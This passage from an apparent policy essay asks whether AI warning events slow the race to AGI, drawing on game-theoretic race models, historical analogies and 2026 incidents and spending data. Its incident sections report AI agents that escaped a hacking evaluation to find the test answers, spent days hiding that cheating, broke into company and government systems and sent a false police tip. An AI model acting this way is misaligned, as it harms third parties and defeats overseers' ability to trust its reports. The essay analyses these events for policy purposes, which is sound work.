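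*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does not include that expectation in its model. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c through misuse, war or loss of control.

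If its rival is cautious, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prize by accelerating, and it loses c. Restraint by both is therefore stable when c is the larger amount. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which puts the dividing line at c = 2. A country's payoffs on either side of the line are:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, c = 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerate, c = 1 | 7 | 5 |
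| Cautious, c = 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate, c = 3 | 5 | 3 |

At c = 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual caution. This is the prisoner's dilemma people usually have in mind when they call the race unavoidable, a description that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes. At c = 3, a country does best by copying its rival. If a warning event raised the feared cost from 1 to 3, mutual restraint would become possible but not guaranteed. If both countries kept racing, each would expect a payoff of 3 instead of 5.

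In the right-hand column c cancels, just as D does in Tan's model. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries bear the cost whether or not the other follows, and speeding up is better by 2 in both cases. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas the real race is already under way. That is a fair description of the present, but companies and governments choose their pace again every year, so a race that has started can still slow if each side comes to believe the other will slow too.

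A warning event might change that belief by making the danger common knowledge, as a fire alarm does by definition. This may be the best theoretical reason to hope for such an event. Abraham and colleagues say that countries need a shared assessment of the danger, and ways to verify each other's conduct, before cooperation can hold. One government becoming alarmed in private would supply neither. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which rivals would rather cooperate but each fears that the other will not. Some company leaders seem to see it this way. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused as well, and Amodei agreed.

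Both countries would also learn from a fire alarm that AGI is near, which could encourage either racing or restraint. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace every round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile they earn returns from ordinary AI. Those returns matter less when AGI is close. A country then has more reason to race if c is below the dividing line, while restraint gets easier if c is above it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race between two powers could create conditions for cooperation.

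### Whether one side's restraint lowers the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that c is just as large when one country accelerates as when both do. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore gains no safety by holding back. If the danger is greater when both accelerate, holding back makes a country somewhat safer even when its rival continues, and enough fear can lead a country to stop on its own.

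*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states have little fear of catastrophe, both race, but if they fear it enough, pausing is best for each whatever the other does. At levels of fear in between, the outcome may depend on trust, or the stronger state may pause while the weaker one races in the hope of overtaking it.

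However, an event that raises fear can also change other parts of the same model. The two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and Roussel and colleagues find that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible also encourages racing. A striking demonstration by the weaker state would reduce both the gap and the uncertainty, so the extra fear would have to outweigh both effects to slow the race.

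In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how a firm can protect itself by slowing down. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may occur and permanently end both firms' profits. Because the risk depends only on how far the more capable firm has advanced, a leader that slows down immediately makes itself safer, and a rival that keeps going adds no risk until it catches up.

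A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. In the simplest case, the disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever capability is ahead of safety. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is between that figure and (1 − g)α, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so racing forever is not an equilibrium.

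With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A warning event that raised the firms' estimate of the disaster rate from 0.4 to 0.7 would make pacing possible, and one that raised it to 1.2 would rule out permanent racing. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and an estimate of 0.7 would rule out permanent racing. Safety spending that raised this speed would therefore make restraint easier to sustain, although Fudenberg and Koh take the speed as given.

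The firms in this model respond to how likely the disaster is, but not to news that it would harm many more people than they had thought, because they count only their own lost profits. This fits the test of Tan's claim, where a lower p slows deployment and a higher D does not.

High risk doesn't guarantee caution either. In the equilibrium where firms pace, a leader that starts too far ahead of safety still races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to the danger. Pacing can also be harder to sustain if a firm can keep a new model secret for some time before releasing it, because the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short. At high risk it can survive any delay, but mutual racing also remains possible, at least under the weaker test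 of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh apply to this case.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, examines firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk from further progress outweighs the extra profit. If firms learn of a rival's stop slowly enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. It can also be an equilibrium when firms suspect that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop, and it is the only one if trust is low enough. A rival that continued at full speed after an alarming accident would give firms good reason to suspect this.

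Whether greater fear slows a race therefore depends mainly on what a side gains by waiting. In a nuclear standoff, as Tan observes, a side that holds its fire survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters a first strike. In Tan's model of an AGI race, waiting offers no such protection, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway.

Most actual accidents fall between those cases. Suppose a rival's failure would harm a side only 80% as much as its own failure would. With the same numbers as before, Tan's preemption threshold would rise from 4 at D = 10 to 6 at D = 20, so greater fear would deter preemption. A limited accident often harms the company responsible more than its rivals, because that company loses customers and faces the lawsuits. But the larger disaster that the accident leads people to fear may still be one that would harm everyone equally.

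### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs. One way is to hold only the leader liable for deploying an unsafe AGI, so that the cost no longer cancels out. A planner who cared about both sides would count the disaster twice. With I = 1, s = 0, p = 0.5 and D = 10, that planner would want AGI to be worth 22 before anyone deployed it. A liability of 2D, or 20, raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 22, and a liability of 10 raises it to 12.

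Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect a fine. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. The required sum may be smaller than the formula implies, because under the formula the developer pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 50% chance in the example. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 10 would deter as much as a liability of 20. Even so, a regulator could impose this on companies far more easily than on rival states, and a government that expected to gain total dominance might be willing to forfeit the deposit.

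The other remedy is to leave the loser with more. If the follower's share s rises to about 45% in the same example, the preemption threshold again reaches 22. With an equal split, neither side gains anything by going first. Tan suggests a treaty based on the windfall clause, an earlier proposal for distributing the profits from advanced AI. Such a treaty would be hard to trust, because the winner would have to honour it after gaining the dominance it had raced for. Courts could enforce the split between companies under one legal system, but not between states.

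Inspection would support both remedies, although Tan warns that it can backfire near the end of a race. A side that learns its rival is months from deploying may rush out an unsafe system. The follower's guaranteed share is meant to remove the incentive to do so.

In Gan's model, three competing developers who race face an illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to 12% if arriving early no longer improved a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize. It would fall to 33% if early arrival still helped but each developer had to count all the danger added by its own research, instead of a third of it. A common rule that dealt with both problems would bring it to 6%. Making the prize half as sensitive to arrival dates would cut it only to 49%, so weak versions of prize-sharing may achieve less than hoped.

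Better safety research reduces the risk less than one might expect while the prize remains. In Gan's model, if each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept capability research at the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing capacity, so the chance falls only to 66%.

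## Dangerous capabilities, escapes and accidents as warnings

In most of the race models, fear slows developers only when it changes what they expect to gain by going first. A real accident can do that by driving away customers and bringing in regulators. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American safety institutions grew and construction of new reactors stalled, which is roughly what optimists want from an AI warning shot. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed voters and politicians, but by December Congress had passed none of the main safety bills, and the largest technology companies had barely changed their spending plans.

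### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no health effects on people nearby.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year. It also stationed inspectors at every plant and demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they were willing to pay for it because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. In Tan's model, a shared danger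 of this kind does not slow a race. But most utilities were regional monopolies, so they could be careful without losing customers to less careful utilities.

The accident's effect on new building is harder to establish. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders had therefore collapsed before the accident, though it made a recovery much less likely. Utilities still finished roughly fifty reactors already under construction, and American nuclear capacity about doubled between 1979 and 1990, so the stall in orders did not show in capacity figures for a decade. France, which had committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, connected dozens of new reactors in the 1980s.

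Three Mile Island therefore raised safety spending while spending on new plants was falling for other reasons. The accident showed that reactors were dangerous but not that they could do anything new, and utilities that became afraid of nuclear power could burn coal instead. By contrast, most of the AI incidents of 2026 required skill from the AI, and they happened while demand for AI was growing very fast.

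### COVID-19 and gain-of-function research

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, drew a much gloomier lesson from COVID-19. In 2022 he argued that the pandemic had been a practice run for AI and that governments had failed it. He judged them by how they handled gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly to study it. Governments pay for much of this work and hardly anyone profits from it, so it should be far easier to stop than AI development, which has enormous commercial forces behind it. Yet after a pandemic that had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, people trying to change the policy had achieved "approximately nothing". Soares saw little reason to expect better after an AI warning shot.

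Several critics replied that he was generalising from one case. Governments and companies repaired their computers before the year 2000, and the United States has paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet nuclear weapons and to track asteroids. These efforts succeeded, but they are odd evidence for warning shots because people acted without waiting for a disaster. In each case experts also agreed on the remedy and few people stood to lose from it, and neither is true of AI.

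Others blamed the campaign rather than the government. President Joe Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30bn for pandemic preparedness, and one participant in the debate thought the money was dropped during negotiations because there was too little public pressure. Another said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, so two years was too soon to give up. A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, so matching their record on the Y2K bug would not be enough. Soares had some sympathy for the idea that good advisers would be more senior by the next crisis.

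He also leaves out the accidents of 2014, when staff at one American government laboratory mishandled anthrax and staff at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody died, but within months the government paused funding for new gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS viruses. These small, embarrassing accidents changed policy faster than the pandemic later did, though the pause lasted only three years, until December 2017.

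One reader had asked Soares whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within a year would change his mind. A restriction came about two and a half years later. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written stricter rules. The order replaced a milder Biden-era policy that was due to take effect the next day.

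This weakens Soares's evidence but doesn't refute him. Trump's order controls federal money and leaves privately funded work to a later plan, so it falls well short of a ban. It came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the White House missed its own September 2025 deadline for the permanent rules. In August 2025 the same administration cancelled about $500m of work on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest in 2020. Officials had learned less about preparing for the next virus than about where this one might have come from. If they took as long over AI, a restriction prompted by the Hugging Face breach would arrive in 2031.

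### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the danger of the model's hacking skill before anyone had suffered from it. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that could use this skill for defence, instead of releasing it to the public. The launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100m in usage credits. Anthropic reasoned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

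The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was soon using Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had been trying since February to block Anthropic as a supplier and had argued in court that the company's tools threatened national security. Amodei also met White House officials to discuss deploying Mythos across the government. By June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for cyberattacks as well, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026). This episode supports the objection more directly than any other in 2026, because the skill that made Mythos too dangerous to sell also made it attractive to a government.

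The same government tried to control such models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of review before release. About two weeks later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned officials of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

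This was a commercial penalty for a developer whose model was seen as dangerous, and it came much faster than anything that followed COVID-19, but it was brief. On 26 June the department restored Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on 30 June it dropped the controls altogether. That month Trump also signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, replacing a Biden-era directive built around civil rights and privacy. Lau and colleagues note that many people read its clause on suppliers who restrict lawful government use as aimed at Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, so Mythos was at most one reason for the memorandum.

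Anthropic raised $65bn in May, soon after the announcement, at a valuation of $965bn, according to Verdict's *Anthropic raises $65bn in Series H round, reaching $965bn valuation*. Of that sum, $15bn came from earlier commitments by cloud companies. Nothing the investors or the company said about the round suggests that alarm about Mythos attracted the rest. Brad Gerstner, whose firm was one of the lead investors, credited adoption by demanding customers, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $47bn. OpenAI, which had no equivalent of Mythos, raised nearly twice as much, $122bn, in its recent round, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek fundraises $7.4 billion*.

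DeepSeek's fundraising is more suggestive. In April the company was said to be raising at least $300m at a valuation of $10bn. It eventually raised about $7.4bn, its first outside money, at a valuation of more than $50bn, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The Chinese state's AI fund was the only outside investor to put money directly into the company and keep voting rights. A Chinese official who had read about Mythos would have had good reason to want a domestic equivalent. But DeepSeek had also released a major new model in April, and nobody has shown that Mythos affected the amount raised.

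### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, when the models escaped to look for the test answers. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, later told a Senate hearing that about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

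After the breach, OpenAI, the company responsible, tightened the controls on its research systems and shut down the unreleased prototype involved. It acknowledged that the tighter controls slowed its research, but the size of the slowdown is not public. OpenAI also used the occasion to promote its models' skills, enrolling Hugging Face in a programme that gives trusted defenders access to the models and encouraging other security teams to apply.

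US policymakers were already working on AI security, and several measures that look like responses to the breach came too early or too soon after it to have been prompted by it. The Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI dates from 14 July, two days before anyone outside Hugging Face had heard of the intrusion. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that officials were considering an independent regulator for AI models, but those officials could not yet have known that OpenAI was involved. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so he must have drafted it beforehand. These dates come from Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

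The link is explicit in other cases. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced a bill on 23 July that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Representative Jay Obernolte used it to argue for more resources for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter saying that society might need a way to gain time. In 2022 a prediction market linked to the debate over Soares's argument gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream capabilities researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Something close to that now seems to have happened, although many of the signatories were probably worried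 already.

The breach at Hugging Face also helped people who wanted capable AI to spread. Nvidia cited Hugging Face's reliance on an open Chinese model when it launched an alliance of companies to build open security tools. In August the White House completed its voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release and exempted every open model, however capable, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By September Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for nearly $13bn, Reuters reported. That money goes to Hugging Face's owners and isn't new research spending, and there is no evidence that the breach led to the sale.

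### More disclosures and the Senate hearing

Other developers soon found similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. It reported a fourth case in September, and Meta disclosed a breach by its agents. OpenAI's agents had got into American and Australian government websites.

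The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were stranger and less impressive. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and avoided a fee for public data on a state website. Sending a false tip takes no special skill. If warnings attract capabilities spending by revealing skill, these incidents should attract almost none, while still giving people a reason to want better control of AI agents.

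At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." By Liu's account, the discussion quickly turned to China. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego found it implausible that a government which controls its internet so tightly would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who thought every senator present wanted stricter liability and new laws, even if that meant moving somewhat more slowly. But the observer was plainly delighted by the hearing, which involved only one subcommittee.

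Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, favoured liability, one of Tan's remedies, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before the hearing, a nonprofit had sued OpenAI over the breach. It did not seek damages but asked the court to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems. Florida went further and sought to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. Investigations like these take up a company's time and add to its legal fees, but none had yet led to a penalty large enough to change the return on building a stronger model.

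### Coxon's resignation

The warning that reached the most people was a resignation post that revealed no accident or new capability. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Lichtenberg points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that insiders had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

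Colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. In Latané and Darley's experiment, the equivalent would be other people in the room getting up and mentioning the smoke. This public support is the nearest thing to a fire alarm in 2026, though it fell well short of making it common knowledge that advanced AI was near.

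Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready to listen because it had turned against data centres earlier in the year, largely over electricity bills. Lambert had instead credited news of AI's power. Both can be right, but anger about electricity restrains capabilities spending directly, whatever people believe about extinction. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects worth about $130bn in the first quarter of 2026, before Mythos, the breach or Coxon. Some of those projects will have moved elsewhere, but the opposition still slowed building more than anything that can be traced to the year's warnings. Lichtenberg also warns that people may come to believe a claim just because they keep hearing it, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he was right.

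Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by 10 September he was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, and that people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections. Republican senators had also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. In the House, eleven AI bills left committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

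The companies moved faster than Congress. Amodei called for slower development and Altman agreed. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September that promised internal controls and outside auditors. Ten days earlier Trump had promised not to hinder the industry's growth in any way.

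OpenAI's pause was the strongest action any developer took against its own commercial interest that autumn. It can't be credited to Coxon alone, because it came just as news broke that OpenAI's agents had got into government websites. It also may not have saved money, since computers that are not training a new model can serve customers or run other research. The alarm may also have led some talented staff to leave developers. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too quickly.

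Polls showed a large shift in public opinion. Mowshowitz cites Shor's finding that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after pollsters reminded them of the risk from China. Mowshowitz doubts that the full shift would survive if the polls allowed for how little most people think about the subject. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two, the poll can't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of losing control of AI.

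The Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections, so the delayed response may still come. Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI safety caucus on 19 November and gave the July breach as a reason. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on severe risks from AI, to cover AI systems that help build their successors.

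Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own draft law, which would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1bn in damage. No incident in 2026 came near those thresholds. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic agreed to reconsider the thresholds.

Investors did not seem frightened. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some weeks later, its shares closed 17% up on their first day of trading, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. Lawyers list every conceivable danger in such filings, and a first-day rise mainly shows that the company could have charged more for its shares. But investors would not have bid the price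 up if they had expected the autumn's alarm to lead to ruinous regulation.

### The 2026 spending forecasts

The four largest spenders updated their forecasts during the year, which allows a rough check on whether the alarm moved capabilities spending in either direction. Platformonomics gives these figures for their capital expenditure in 2026:

| Forecast for 2026, $bn | January | Late July | Late October |
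|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The July breach is unlikely to explain the rise of about $80bn in companies' spending forecasts between January and the end of July. OpenAI took responsibility only on 21 July, and companies prepare their forecasts over weeks. They also order data centres and chips so far ahead that they could hardly have turned the news into extra spending within the same year. Some of the rise may be a response to Mythos, which came between the January and July forecasts, but sales also grew fast during those months. About two fifths of the rise comes from Microsoft, whose January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate rather than the company's own.

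The October forecasts are the first that could reflect the breach, the later disclosures and Coxon's resignation. The midpoint of the total barely changed, falling from $732.5bn to $730bn. Microsoft lowered its figure because suppliers delivered capacity late, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Neither change looks like a reaction to fear or excitement.

The events may have had an effect even though the forecast stayed flat. It most likely stayed flat because too little of the year was left for anyone to change much. By the end of September the four companies had already spent more than $515bn, about 70% of the year's total, and had presumably committed most of the rest. But if the forecast had kept rising at the pace of the first half of the year, it would have reached about $775bn by October, so the events could have lowered it by some $45bn. Or some managers may have grown cautious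 while others rushed to buy, with the two effects cancelling out. The figures also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers at the centre of the incidents, except where they rent computers from the four.

Expectations for 2027 are more informative, because the companies still had time to change those plans. In October Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google expected a significant increase. These forecasts rule out a general retreat, but they don't show that the alarm pushed spending up. Even if Fitzgerald's guess of a trillion dollars for 2027 is right, total spending would grow by $260–280bn that year, compared with $304–324bn in 2026, and the growth rate would fall from more than 70% to less than 40%. These numbers don't support the strong version of the objection, in which frightening events set off a new burst of spending.

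The four companies' finances may limit their spending more than fear does. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was about $62bn over the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. They will have to borrow to pay for a larger share of what they build next. A serious accident in 2027 could therefore restrain spending more than the incidents of 2026 did, because lenders as well as the companies' boards would have to stay calm.

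## What warning events have added to safety spending

Safety spending has grown at least sevenfold since 2022. It has probably risen relative to the largest technology companies' capital expenditure, but the estimates are too rough to tell whether it has risen or fallen relative to what AI developers spend on research. Most of the new charitable money comes from Coefficient Giving, which had planned the increase before the alarming incidents of summer 2026.

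### Charities and staff

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and projects a total of over $1bn for 2026. For other donors, the best source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, an online grants platform, updated on 1 November. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects two estimates, for 2019 and 2020.

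| Year | Charitable money for AI safety | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $40m | |
| 2020 | $10–50m | |
| 2022 | under $200m, judging from staff numbers | about 400 |
| 2024 | about $240m from four funders | |
| 2025 | about $570m | about 1,100 |
| 2026 | about $1.85bn expected | |

The totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of Manifund's entries, many of which are best guesses from public information. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another to distribute. Manifund attributes $409m to Coefficient Giving in 2025, $58m more than the funder's own figure, because Manifund counts every grant from two funds in the public grants database. That database leaves out some large grants, including $160m for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

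Many of these grants pay for several years of work, so the 2026 figure overstates what safety organisations will spend that year. For example, Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68m over three years.

Not every charitable funder gave much more after ChatGPT's release. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gave $33m in 2023, $41m in 2024 and $35m in 2025. The unrelated collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, also hides some of ChatGPT's effect on giving. It ended a charitable fund that had committed well over $100m that year to various causes, including AI safety.

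About 300 of the 400 safety staff in 2022 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. By 2025, about 600 staff did technical research and about 500 did other work. The 2025 count covers 115 entries for organisations and teams, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. It misses many university researchers, and probably people in Chinese institutes, who don't describe their work as AI safety. It also includes some people who work on broader questions. A member of one Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on risks from very advanced AI.

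### What the companies spend

AI companies mostly keep their safety budgets secret, so the largest part of safety spending may also be the part we know least about. The columnist Parmy Olson tried to count their safety staff instead. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) writes that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

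OpenAI had about 200 of those people and xAI two or three. Mentat objects that the count uses no common definition of safety work. The total workforce also includes salespeople and lawyers, so 3.4% is not safety's share of research. Still, the figure suggests that the 2025 staff count was too low for companies, since it listed only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

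Companies may spend much more on safety than one would estimate from staff numbers, because they also pay for computing. Anthropic spent at least $5.93bn on training, research and internal computing in the first half of 2026. In the one week that Anthropic measured, safety received 6% of research computing. The same share of the $5.93bn would be about $360m in six months. At that rate, Anthropic alone would spend more on safety in a year than all the charities in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025. One week is a weak basis for this estimate, and safety probably receives a smaller share of spending on training commercial models than of spending on other research.

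### Britain and the United States

Britain's main AI safety body grew out of the government's response to ChatGPT. In April 2023 the government promised £100m for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The taskforce was also meant to build British AI capability, but it soon focused on testing models for dangerous abilities. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

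ChatGPT is very likely the reason the taskforce existed in that form, because the announcement cited it and officials had no comparable plan before. But in March 2023 the government had also promised about £900m for supercomputers, including a national resource for AI research. That was about nine times what it initially promised the taskforce, although some of the money would have gone to other sciences, and a later government shelved and then revived the largest machine.

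The American government followed with its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Congress gave it up to $10m the next March. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its allocation is still $10m a year. The British institute's annual budget is about £66m, according to Mint, which is roughly eight to nine times as much.

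The American centre has also lost some of its independence and public role. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the White House could bring the centre more money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

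Congress has considered larger budgets. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in early June 2026 would have authorised $100m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, Tech Jack Solutions reported. Three weeks later a House committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would authorise $20m a year for 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both proposals came before the Hugging Face breach. They would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

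The $10m leaves out other public research. Manifund lists AI Forge, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which offers universities about $1.5m per award for work on understanding and controlling AI. But public spending on capabilities is still much larger. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5bn for AI in science, which is 500 times the centre's annual budget.

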